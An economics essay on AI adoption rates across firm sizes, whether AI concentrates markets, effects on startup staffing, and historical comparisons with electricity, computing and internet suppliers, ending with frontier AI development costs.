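Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the answers from the six surveys up to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 250 or more | 40.7% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
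| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |

AI use is lowest among firms with five to nine people and slightly higher among the smallest firms, perhaps because their owners write letters and do the marketing themselves. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the same survey, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

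AI use rose first among large firms that year. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In May, fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI. The smallest firms have since begun to adopt it too, but they have not caught up, because the rate among the largest firms rose by about 11 points between February and October.

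These rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When it asked about any business function, about 18% did, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. In October 2026 a presidential order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which barely changed the answers. The low response rate is a larger problem. Only about 10% of businesses replied in the winter of 2025–26, so the figures will be wrong if AI users are more or less likely than others to reply.

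Other measures of AI adoption range from 6% to 69% of firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and 69% said their firms used AI. Use was higher at younger and more productive firms. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that only 5.7% of American firms had posted a job mentioning AI by November 2025.

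Indeed's data show by far the steepest rise in AI adoption with firm size. Half of the top 1% of firms had advertised an AI job, compared with 1.3% of the bottom third, and that top 1% posted almost 90% of all AI-related adverts. But Indeed ranks firms by the number of jobs they post, which exaggerates the gap. If every advert had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, 1% of firms that posted one job would count as adopters, compared with 63% of firms that posted 100.

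Employment gives a fairer comparison. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and that these firms had 32% of employees. The average user employed about 2.1 times as many people as the average non-user. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that fewer than 6% of firms used AI in 2018 and that they had just over 18% of employees, which makes the ratio at least 3.4. The comparison is rough because the 2018 survey asked about five technologies, including automated factory vehicles, but it suggests that AI has spread from very large firms towards ordinary ones.

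Whether a firm has adopted AI is also a poor guide to how much it uses it. Among the firms using AI that Bonney and colleagues studied, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines which US listed companies bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the corporate version of OpenAI's chatbot. The top 5% of companies in each industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to buy it than the rest, but larger buyers used it less per employee. If use per employee also falls with size among smaller firms, which the study does not cover, counting adopters overstates larger firms' lead in using AI.

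### Market shares before and after 2019

The evidence that AI helps large firms gain market share comes mostly from the 2010s. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) found that between 2010 and 2018 large firms were more likely to invest in AI and to grow with it, and that industries with more AI workers became more concentrated. Firooz and colleagues reproduced this result and repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2025.

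The researchers had no direct record of which firms used AI, so they used a database covering most American job adverts to calculate the share of each firm's adverts that asked for AI skills. Nationally, this share rose from about 0.5% in 2010 to 2.6% in 2025. They then tested whether concentration among listed companies rose more in industries where AI hiring rose more. They compared industries within the same broad sector and adjusted for each industry's initial sales, employment and wages.

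The table shows how much more each measure changed in an industry where AI hiring grew by one standard deviation more than in another.

| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firm's share of sales | +8.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | +30% | +0.6% |
| Average markup | +5% | +4% |

The margin of error on the recent estimate for the leading firm's share runs from roughly −2.5 to +2.7 points, which is narrow enough to rule out an effect close to the earlier 8.1 points. However, markups rose with AI hiring in both periods, so the firms that hired AI staff do not seem to have faced tougher competition on price.

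The measured link between AI and concentration may have weakened because AI stopped favouring the leading firms, or because job adverts became a worse guide to which firms use AI. In 2015 a retailer that wanted AI to forecast demand usually had to hire people to build it. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, an accountancy firm has been able to use AI every day without advertising for a specialist. If many of the new users don't advertise for AI staff, the measured link would weaken even if the true link had not.

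The data also leave out private companies. If a listed leader and its listed rivals lose the same proportion of their customers to a private start-up, the leader's share of listed companies' sales stays the same. Firooz and colleagues caution that their results are correlations and do not necessarily show cause and effect, and this applies to both periods.

There is little evidence from outside the United States. Lu, Phillips and Yang (2024), cited by Firooz and colleagues, found that AI adoption in China was associated with rising concentration. This fits the American result for the 2010s but does not test whether the link has since faded.

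### Why concentration could rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which a firm must pay a fixed cost, for example to retrain staff and reorganise work, before it can use AI. It then pays for AI and for skilled people to operate it, and these replace some of its other workers. Only firms above a certain level of productivity find this worthwhile, so the largest adopt first.

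When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it use more of it, cut their costs and take customers from other firms. Some smaller firms also start to use AI and win customers back. While AI is expensive, few small firms are close to adopting it, so a price cut mainly benefits existing users. Once AI is cheap enough, further price cuts benefit new users more.

To illustrate the pattern, suppose an industry has one leader with 40% of sales, three mid-sized firms with 10% each and six small firms with 5% each. Suppose also that AI multiplies a firm's ability to attract sales by some factor, and that firms share the market in proportion to that ability.

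| Price of AI | Who uses it | Gain for each user | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nobody | – | 40% |
| High | The leader | 50% | 50% |
| Lower | The leader | 80% | 55% |
| Lower still | The leader and the mid-sized firms | 100% | 47% |
| Very low | Everyone | 100% | 40% |

In the researchers' calibrated model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. They put American adoption at about 18% and predict that concentration will fall as AI spreads further. Adoption has since reached 25%, which would be well past the peak.

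I would not rely on the 15% turning point. Firooz and colleagues chose the model's settings to match several facts, including the 18% adoption rate, and the fitted model produces a rate of 15.2%. That is almost exactly at the turning point, so slightly different settings could put the model economy on either side of it. The 18% also depends on how the Census Bureau worded its question. If the Bureau had kept its narrower wording, the researchers would have fitted the model to a rate nearer 10%, and the turning point might have moved too.

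The timing of adoption is also hard to reconcile with the model. On the Bureau's original question, adoption was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, and even on the broader question it passed 15% only recently. Most of the years from 2019 to 2025 therefore fall in the phase when the model predicts that concentration rises with AI. The model could explain a weaker link between AI and concentration near the peak, but it does not obviously explain a link close to zero over the whole period.

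Firms in the model also adopt strictly in order of productivity, and so of size. In the Census figures for October 2026, however, 59% of the largest firms were not using AI, while 23% of the smallest were. The more small firms adopt early, the weaker the initial rise in concentration should be. The model has a fixed number of firms, so it cannot show what happens if AI makes it easier to start one. The researchers label the paper an incomplete draft, and it compares long-run outcomes without estimating how long an industry takes to move between them.

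These objections weaken the forecast more than the logic behind it. That logic follows Reichardt's point that a high fixed cost helps large firms most while it keeps other firms from adopting the technology.

### The advantage of a firm's own data

Large firms might keep their lead if AI works better with more data, because they have more customers, transactions and records. An online retailer with a million orders a day can train a system to predict returns more accurately than a rival with a thousand. Suppose that every firm in the made-up industry uses AI, but the leader's data raise its gain from 100% to 150%. Its share then settles at 45% instead of returning to 40%.

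Firooz and colleagues tested this by letting firms in their model combine AI with their own data, which accumulate in proportion to output. Concentration still rises and then falls. But firms in the model can also sell their data to AI producers in a competitive market, so rivals get some of the benefit of a large firm's data through better AI. A bank or a hospital group may be unable or unwilling to sell its records, in which case the leader's advantage could last longer than the model implies.

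The value of data also depends on how AI improves. According to Firooz and colleagues' summary, Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) found that when computing got cheaper, as it did after Amazon began renting out servers, large firms with a lot of data gained and industries became more concentrated. But when AI got better at processing raw data, as it did with the language models that followed the invention of the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT), smaller firms that had used little AI gained and concentration fell.

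The first of these findings and the evidence that rented servers made it cheaper to launch start-ups can both be true, because cheap computing also lets a company with years of records analyse all of them. Language models help firms in a different way, by working directly with ordinary text. A small law firm, for example, has plenty of contracts and letters but never had the staff to turn them into tables that older kinds of AI could use.

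*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also separates generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from older kinds. Firms that adopted the older kinds did not gain significantly more market power. For generative AI, the paper has evidence only on which firms are exposed to it, which suggests opportunities for smaller firms but also advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities. The link with concentration is clearer among firms that develop AI. Where a few firms do most AI innovation, sales tend to be more concentrated, and firms that patent AI raise their markups faster, especially in information and communication technology.

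Companies that use AI to set prices may be an exception. Adams and colleagues (2026), also cited by Firooz and colleagues, found that large firms were more likely to let AI set their prices, and that firms that did so grew faster and had higher markups. These systems learn from a firm's own sales, so a large seller's system has more data to learn from.

### Little change in staff at most firms

Most companies report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey for the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. The answers were similar two years earlier, and Tabarrok notes that they varied little by firm size. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment or productivity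 over three years.

The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. If the executives are right, sales per worker will rise a little, but far too little to account for a gap between concentration in sales and in jobs as large as the historical one.

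Bonney and colleagues found that firms reported staff cuts more often if they had introduced AI in more business functions or invested more in changing their operations. Once the researchers accounted for those two factors, individual workers' use of AI, for example to draft a report, had no significant link with cuts. This fits the history of computers, in which firms saved labour by reorganising work and not simply by giving people a new tool. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially, although this may be because better-run firms do more of everything.

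Among very large companies, those that use AI most thoroughly have more staff. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) grades 500 of the largest US listed companies by how thoroughly they use AI. Outside the technology sector, companies with moderate use had 2% to 6% fewer employees than those with minimal use, while the deepest users had about 20% more. In the technology sector, headcount rose with each grade, reaching 36% more at the top. The paper suggests that large firms use AI more deeply because they can spread the fixed cost of adoption over more revenue. But the comparison covers a single point in time, so the pattern could also result from AI helping firms to grow.

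### Start-ups with smaller teams

New companies can organise around AI from the start, so any effect on staffing should appear there first. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, studied start-ups from Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies, and American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 2020 and 2024. Those built around AI had 25% fewer staff than other start-ups in the same industry and cohort. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower.

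Investors valued the two groups about equally, although the AI start-ups had only about three quarters as many employees, which implies about a third more value per employee. Kim and Koning attribute much of this difference to AI built into the product rather than AI that helps staff with existing work. For example, a company that sells automated bookkeeping software needs fewer bookkeepers than one that sells bookkeeping services. But firms that build AI products may differ in other ways from firms that don't, and valuations reflect investors' expectations rather than current sales.

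Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, came closer to isolating the effect of AI by following 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They counted staff from public LinkedIn profiles and used the jobs people held at each firm just before ChatGPT's release to estimate how many of the firm's tasks generative AI could do. They then compared more and less exposed start-ups before and after the release, allowing for separate trends in each industry and each state.

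Staff numbers had followed the same path in both groups beforehand. Afterwards, employment fell by about 8% at a start-up whose tasks were all exposed, relative to one with no exposure. The average start-up had 11 employees and an exposure of 31%, which implies a fall of about 2.4%, or a quarter of a person. The decline came from people leaving, with almost no change in hiring, and was mostly among junior staff and people who carried out work rather than managed it.

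Two comparisons support the idea that AI caused the fall. Employment fell by roughly 19% at exposed start-ups whose founders had a computer science degree, but by only 3% to 5% at those whose founders had no technical background. Employment also fell by about 14% where AI could do the core tasks of people's jobs, and rose by about 19% where AI could do only supplementary tasks, such as writing documentation.

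The timing raises doubts about whether AI caused the fall, which began in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had had time to reorganise around it. Venture funding was also shrinking as interest rates rose, which could have hurt exposed firms more. Gupta and colleagues found the same fall when they left out every start-up that had raised venture capital, and again when they left out technology industries. These are strong checks, but quick cuts by founders who expected AI to replace people would look the same in the data as cuts made after it had done so.

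### More new firms, and no more jobs

ChatGPT's release was also followed by more start-ups. Gupta and colleagues compared markets, each an industry within a state, and found that start-up formation rose 6% in the more exposed ones. The average start-up in those markets, counting new and existing ones, had 4% fewer staff. Together, these changes imply a rise of about 2% in total employment, but the researchers' own estimate is close to zero.

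Investors responded to AI much as they had when start-ups could first rent servers. Those who had invested most in markets exposed to AI made 7% more investments, and the average first investment was 12% smaller. Outcomes were better this time. Start-ups exposed to AI were about a fifth more likely than before to receive venture funding, whereas the earlier rise in experimentation had come with weaker long-term performance. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to labour costs, which AI lowers throughout a company's life, whereas renting servers mainly removed an up-front expense.

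This is the best evidence so far for the prediction that cheaper coordination and inputs lead to more and smaller firms, but it covers a small part of the economy. The start-ups in the sample employed about a million people, under 1% of American private-sector jobs, and all of them were the kind of company that might attract venture capital, which excludes new plumbing businesses and hairdressers. Some of the new firms may also exist because investors wanted to fund AI products, an effect that would fade if their enthusiasm did.

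New firms may not stay independent. *Competition in the age of AI* finds a lively AI start-up sector, but large incumbents often buy the start-ups. An acquired start-up counts as a new firm in the year it opens, and a few years later its sales count as part of a large firm's.

### When fewer staff means a smaller firm

Gupta and colleagues also had sales figures for 45% of their start-ups. Exposed firms became about 20% more likely to rank in the top quarter by sales, and also by sales per employee. At the 20% of firms they could trace on the code-hosting site GitHub, contributions rose by 64%. The sales figures are better evidence, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of doubtful value. Both measures suggest that exposed start-ups shrank in staff but not in output.

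Headcount and sales can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about a firm's size. In the Census table, a company that goes from 20 employees to 15 drops a size class even if it keeps all its customers. A third measure, value added, can differ from both. The next table compares three imaginary start-ups, each with $3 million in annual sales and an average salary of $120,000, which is about the average in Gupta and colleagues' data.

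| | Conventional | AI-based, cheap AI | AI-based, expensive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Sales | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Payroll | $2.4m | $1.8m | $1.8m |
| Bought from other firms | $0.2m | $0.3m | $0.8m |
| Value added | $2.8m | $2.7m | $2.2m |
| Profit | $0.4m | $0.9m | $0.4m |

If AI is cheap, the firm has a quarter fewer staff but adds almost as much value as before, because it has automated the work and kept the savings. Calling it smaller would be misleading. If AI is expensive, the firm has in effect replaced five employees with a supplier, and both its headcount and its value added have fallen. The supplier's value added has grown by the same amount, and most AI suppliers are not small.

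The valuations that Kim and Koning report are weak evidence about which case is more common. If AI start-ups sold as much as other start-ups and kept what they saved on payroll, investors should value them more highly, and on average they do not. The savings may be going to AI suppliers, or to customers through lower prices, or AI start-ups may sell less. Their accounts would be needed to tell which.

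### What would separate the views

To test whether AI helps small firms compete, sales by age of firm would be a better measure than the number of new firms. If companies under five years old have 5% of an industry's sales, a 6% rise in their number, with sales per firm unchanged, would lift their share only to about 5.3%. If AI does help small firms compete, young companies should gain a much larger share than this in the industries that use AI most. If it favours large firms, young companies' share should stay flat or fall however many open. Researchers would also have to keep counting start-ups separately after incumbents buy them, or the figures for old firms would include the most successful newcomers.

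Data on outsourcing would test the coordination view more directly, since that view implies that firms' purchases from other firms should rise as a share of their sales. The measure must exclude spending on AI itself. Otherwise, a start-up that buys expensive AI from one large supplier would appear to have outsourced its work to many small ones.

To test the fixed-cost view, researchers could compare industries where firms mostly rent ready-made AI with industries where they build systems around their own data. Job adverts mainly identify firms that build AI, while the Census survey also includes firms that only use it, so firms in an industry with many AI users and few AI job adverts are probably renting. On the fixed-cost view, concentration should fall in these industries as AI spreads and keep rising in industries where firms build their own. If AI simply favours large firms, concentration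 would rise in both.

Data on how AI affects market concentration in the United States will take time to arrive, because the studies that cover private as well as listed companies rely heavily on the economic census. The Census Bureau conducts it every five years, and the next one covers 2027.

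## The companies that supplied electricity, computers and internet services

Power companies, computer makers and internet companies had large fixed costs that most of their customers avoided. Such costs can still limit the number of suppliers, as in the rented-machine example. In all three industries, many companies entered early and a few later led. New kinds of computer eroded IBM's lead, while Congress broke up the largest electricity groups.

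### Why power stations grew

Edison's first stations sent direct current only a few blocks, so one city could have several electricity companies. Each needed a franchise, the city's permission to run wires along its streets. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cities often granted several franchises and let the companies compete. Hopkins and Bond, in *Scientific American Reference Book*, count 3,620 central stations around the time of the 1902 census, 815 of them municipal.

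Alternating current and the steam turbine then favoured larger suppliers. Alternating current could be sent much further than direct current, and from 1896 a plant at Niagara Falls powered Buffalo, more than 20 miles away. Turbines cost less per unit of capacity than steam engines, and the saving grew with size. In 1902 American power companies had 797 megawatts of steam engines and 119 of turbines. By 1917 they had 1,186 megawatts of steam engines and 4,693 of turbines. The fuel the companies burned per kilowatt-hour fell by more than three quarters between 1902 and 1932.

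A large turbine produces cheap electricity only if customers use most of its capacity for much of the day. Electricity is hard to store, so a supplier needs enough capacity for the busiest hour, and most of that capacity earns nothing at other times. Suppose a district's lamps need 100 kilowatts for six hours in the evening, and a factory needs 80 kilowatts for ten hours during the day. Separate plants would need 180 kilowatts of capacity in total, but a shared plant would need only 100. A plant serving only the lamps would sell 6 kilowatt-hours a day for each kilowatt of capacity, while the shared plant would sell 14, making its fixed cost per kilowatt-hour less than half as high.

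Early power companies sold mostly light, and many ran only in the evening. To attract daytime customers, they offered low rates to factories and electric railways. Gould (1946), in *Electric Light and Power*, reports that lighting's share of their revenue fell from 84.6% in 1902 to 60.6% in 1917. Output rose tenfold, and average revenue per kilowatt-hour fell from 3.36 cents to 1.97 cents. Part of that fall came from selling a larger share of electricity to factories, which paid less, so an ordinary household's rate may have fallen by less.

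Factories could also generate their own power, which limited what a utility could charge them. In 1902 power companies owned about 41% of the country's generating capacity, and factories, railways and mines owned most of the rest. By 1929 the power companies' share was 77%. Large customers still paid less in 1937, an average of 1.14 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 3.43 for small businesses and 4.32 for households. Gould attributes the low industrial rates to economies of scale, off-peak use and long contracts.

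### The holding companies

In 1892 Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, became president of Chicago Edison, which the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Samuel Insull* describes as one of several electric companies in the city. No company with only a fraction of Chicago's customers could have used the full capacity of the largest turbines, so Insull bought the others. He had bought 20 utilities by 1907, according to Brewminate's *Powering a Generation*, and he often turned their power stations into substations that distributed power from bigger plants.

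Fixed costs explain mergers within a city much better than they explain the national groups that followed. *Magnitude of Electric Industry*, a newspaper item on a survey at the end of 1923, counts 5,600 power companies and 110 holding companies, which own controlling stakes in other companies. According to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 16 groups generated 76.4% of private utilities' output at their peak in 1929–32, and three of them generated 44.5%. The historian Harold Platt told PBS that Insull's companies apparently controlled about an eighth of the country's electricity in 1929.

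Nobody could yet send power economically over very long distances, so utilities in distant states could not share a turbine. The Federal Trade Commission, which studied the industry for seven years, found that groups had bought scattered utilities without regard to efficiency. A group could still raise money for its members and share engineers among them, but some groups charged their own utilities 50% to over 300% more than the services cost.

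Investors could control groups of utilities with very little money. Suppose a utility has assets of 1,000 and has raised 800 of that from bonds and non-voting shares. Its voting shares are worth 200, so about 100 buys control. A holding company raises that 100 in the same way, with voting shares of 20, so 10 controls it. A second holding company raises the 10 in the same way, so an investor with 1 controls the whole business. According to the SEC report, in five groups in 1931, holders of common stock worth less than 1% of the group's assets controlled the whole group. The borrowing also made the groups fragile, because companies owe interest whatever they earn. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies went bankrupt.

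### How law set the number of power companies

State regulation began in earnest around 1907 and covered almost every state by about 1920, according to Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*. A state commission typically approved prices that covered a utility's costs plus a fair return on its investment, and protected its territory from competitors. Industry leaders welcomed regulation. Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, argue that they accepted limits on their profits in exchange for a secure monopoly, which they expected to make borrowing cheaper. Bond data for 1910 to 1919 show that regulation made borrowing only slightly cheaper.

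Two sets of wires along the same street cost more than one, so many cities would probably have ended up with a single electricity supplier even without regulation. Regulation made that outcome permanent. Hausman and Neufeld's *How politics, economics, and institutions shaped electric utility regulation* (2011) likewise attributes the rules partly to the industry's costs and partly to politics.

The states could not control groups that operated across their borders, because the Supreme Court had barred them from regulating matters that directly affected interstate commerce, including wholesale power sales between states. Congress therefore passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. Multi-state groups had to register with the SEC, and each could generally keep only one connected system in one region, plus closely related businesses. They also needed approval to issue securities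 and had to provide services to their own utilities at cost.

The SEC had largely finished the reorganisation by 1952. In 1995 there were 15 registered holding companies and several hundred exempt ones, most of them confined to one state or area. The exempt companies held 57.6% of the assets of investor-owned electric utilities in 1993, and the registered ones 18.9%. The Act therefore ended the sprawling national groups but not the holding company itself. Many historians had credited a New Deal tax on dividends between companies with ending such pyramids, but *The Corporate Pyramid Fable* attributes the end of the utility pyramids to the 1935 Act and argues that pyramids were already rare outside utilities. Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2019), in *The great pyramids of America*, instead find them throughout the American economy of the 1930s.

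Governments also became suppliers. Private utilities generated 94% of all utility electricity in 1932. By 1950 federal plants, many at large dams, generated over 12%, and cooperatives and other public bodies almost 7%. *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)* (Brent, 2023) notes that Congress repealed the 1935 Act in 2005.

### IBM and the split into layers

A computer maker's largest fixed cost is design. IBM spent $5 billion developing System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ancient History of System/360*. IBM's sales in 1970 were $7.2 billion. A company with 70% of the market could spread such a cost over 14 times the sales of a rival with 5%. Customers could also move from a small System/360 to a large one without rewriting their programs, which they would have had to do if they switched to another maker's incompatible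 machine.

Mainframes were the large computers that companies and governments used. The online *History of Computer Communications* counts seven makers in the first generation of mainframes and sixteen in the second. IBM remained the largest despite the new competitors, with 70% to 80% of the market in the 1960s. *Mainframe and Minicomputers*, a set of Stony Brook University course slides, puts IBM's share at 70% throughout the decade.

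Rivals did better with machines that IBM's main customers did not need. Digital Equipment Corporation, a newcomer, sold minicomputers, which were small and cheap enough for a laboratory or a single department. Personal computers followed in the 1970s. IBM entered that market in 1981 and soon led it. But it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both companies could sell to anyone else. Other manufacturers soon made compatible machines.

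In 1999 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein described how customers had become able to combine layers such as chips, operating systems and applications from different companies, instead of buying a whole system from one. Each layer had its own leader. The change came mostly between 1985 and 1995, and by the end of that period hundreds of firms were making compatible parts. Individual layers could still be very concentrated. In 1999 a federal judge found that Microsoft had supplied over 90% of the operating systems for Intel-compatible personal computers every year for a decade.

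IBM failed to lead each new market despite having money, engineers and customers. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) uses IBM and Microsoft to illustrate how often a dominant firm loses its lead when the technology changes. One explanation is diseconomies of scope, which arise when one company runs two businesses less well than two separate companies would. For example, a firm known for expensive, reliable machines may hesitate to put its name on a cheap one, or to let the cheaper machine take sales from its existing products.

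Antitrust law also had some influence. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, says Congress and the Department of Justice actively pursued an anti-IBM policy after the Second World War. The department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, by which time minicomputers and personal computers had already changed the industry. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit discouraged IBM from shutting out competitors.

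### Internet access, and then internet services

In the 1990s a company could sell internet access with modems, a connection to the wider network and a local phone number, because customers reached it over telephone lines that others had built. Shane Greenstein and Thomas Downes mapped more than 40,000 local dial-up access points in 1997 and 1998 and found thousands of small local markets (Greenstein, NBER Reporter, 2000). Greenstein's *Building the Virtual World* covers the services of 2,089 providers in the summer of 1998. Supply was still uneven, and around the end of the decade America Online had about half of the subscribing households.

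Faster connections raised the fixed cost of providing internet service, since a provider needed a suitable line into each home. The Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, cites an estimate of over 5,000 internet providers using ordinary phone lines, but names cable firms and local telephone companies, which already had the wires, as the main suppliers of broadband.

Online services also became concentrated because of network effects, meaning each user gains from other people using the service. Suppose 100 people each value a social network at one point for every other member. Network A has 80 of them, and Network B has 20, but B's features are better by 30 points for each user. A member of B gets 49 points and would get 80 by switching to A, so B's members have reason to leave.

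| | Stays put | Switches alone |
|---|---|---|
| Member of A | 79 points | 50 points |
| Member of B | 49 points | 80 points |

Everyone on B gains by switching to A, and nobody on A gains by switching to B, so all 100 end up on A with 99 points each. If they had all moved to B together, each would have had 129. A new service with no members would need features worth more than 99 points to attract anyone. People are less likely to get stuck this way when they care only about a few friends, who can move as a group, or when they can use both services at once.

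Network effects can also work between two groups, such as computer users and programmers. More people buy an operating system that runs more programs, and programmers write for the system that more people have, which helps explain Microsoft's lead. The effect is less direct in web search, where one person gains nothing immediately when another searches, but a company that handles more searches can learn faster which results people want. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google, which handled almost 90% of American searches in 2020, had illegally maintained its monopoly through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers.

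Cloud computing resembles power generation more than it resembles a social network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the leading providers, have to build data centres before they can rent them out. Their customers are busiest at different times, so a shared data centre needs less spare capacity than separate ones would, just as the shared power plant did.

### Comparing the three

| Supply | Main fixed cost | Early on | Most concentrated | Later |
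|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Turbines and wires | 3,620 stations, about 1902 | 16 groups with 76% of private output, 1929–32 | 15 multi-state groups and several hundred exempt ones, 1995 |
| Computers | Designing the machines | 7 mainframe makers, 1950s | IBM with 70–80%, 1960s | A different leader in each layer |
| Internet access | Lines into homes | Thousands of providers, late 1990s | Not clear | Mainly cable and telephone companies |
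| Web search | Software and data centres | Several search engines, 1990s | Google with almost 90%, 2020 | Not yet known |

Small customers gained access to all three technologies while a few firms led the supply. The price of household electricity fell from about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour at the start of the century to 5.6 cents in 1932. The holding companies grew during those years, but better turbines explain much of the fall in price, and the SEC report concludes that the groups' debts and internal fees tended to prevent further cuts.

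The histories of IBM and Microsoft support the idea that a new kind of product threatens a leader more than a direct rival does. Microsoft, for example, kept its lead in personal computers while Apple and Google took the lead in smartphones. Search and social networks are partial exceptions, because Google overtook older search engines and Facebook overtook MySpace with better versions of much the same service. But both did so while their markets were young and most eventual users had not yet chosen a service. The electricity industry can't be used to test the idea, because one supplier's current is as good as another's and the law kept most rivals out.

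State commissions protected a single electricity supplier in each area, while the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 increased the number of independent electricity groups across the country. The Act gave households little additional choice, since each had one supplier before and after. The number of electricity groups nationwide is therefore not comparable to the number of search engines, which compete for the same users everywhere.

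Three cases are too few to support a rule, and these three are not independent, since computers need electricity and the internet needs computers. They are also mostly American. Britain nationalised its electricity supply in the 1940s, so fixed costs much like America's led to a very different number of owners. Hindsight also affects estimates of market share. IBM's share in the 1970s depends on whether minicomputers belong in the same market as mainframes, which became obvious only after minicomputers had taken over some of the mainframes' work. The electricity industry reached its peak concentration almost fifty years after Edison's Pearl Street station opened. Businesses took up the internet in large numbers only about thirty years ago, so the present leaders in search and cloud computing may be near their peak or well short of it.

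## How many companies can build frontier AI?

As of early December 2026, three companies sell the most capable AI models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several others are a few months behind. Like the power companies and computer makers before them, these developers spend heavily before they have any customers. But in AI, the up-front cost has been roughly tripling every year, and each additional customer is still expensive to serve.

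### What a frontier model costs

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts with pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. A developer pays for this once, then pays a smaller sum each time it adapts the model to a particular use, and after that pays for the computing behind every answer.

Korinek and Vipra cite one estimate that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on leading training runs had grown 3.09-fold a year. At that pace, a leading run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. They mention that trillion-dollar models are possible by the end of the decade, though on these figures they would arrive in 2031. They expect the growth to slow eventually, because no industry can outgrow the whole economy forever.

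Such estimates usually cover only the final run and leave out the trial runs before it, so company accounts are a better guide. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), a Chinese financial news agency, reports that about $19 billion of the spending was on research and development and nearly $6 billion was on sales, marketing and other expenses. The remaining $9 billion or so presumably went mostly on serving users.

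Data used to be nearly free, because developers collected text from the public web. That supply is running short, and 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software by the time Korinek and Vipra wrote. Developers now generate much of their training material with other models, so they pay for computing instead of data. They also build virtual environments in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes, a method called reinforcement learning. Part of the cost of data now goes to paying the engineers who design these environments.

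Staff are expensive because few people have trained a frontier model, and those who have prefer employers with plenty of computing power. A newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, in a deal that included a $650 million licence payment.

A developer pays for all of this however many customers it has. The cost of serving customers, however, grows with use, and today's models do long tasks that need a lot of computing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that among the ten highest-scoring models it showed, the average cost of a task in its tests ranged from $0.96 to $13.04. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.98 a task on its lowest effort setting, where it scored 35, and $10.04 on its highest, where it scored 58. Much of what customers buy is therefore computing that the developer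 must pay for each time they use the model.

Those prices include any profit, but Anthropic's accounts give an upper limit on the cost. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers therefore cost at most 55 cents per dollar of revenue, and less if some of the spending was for training.

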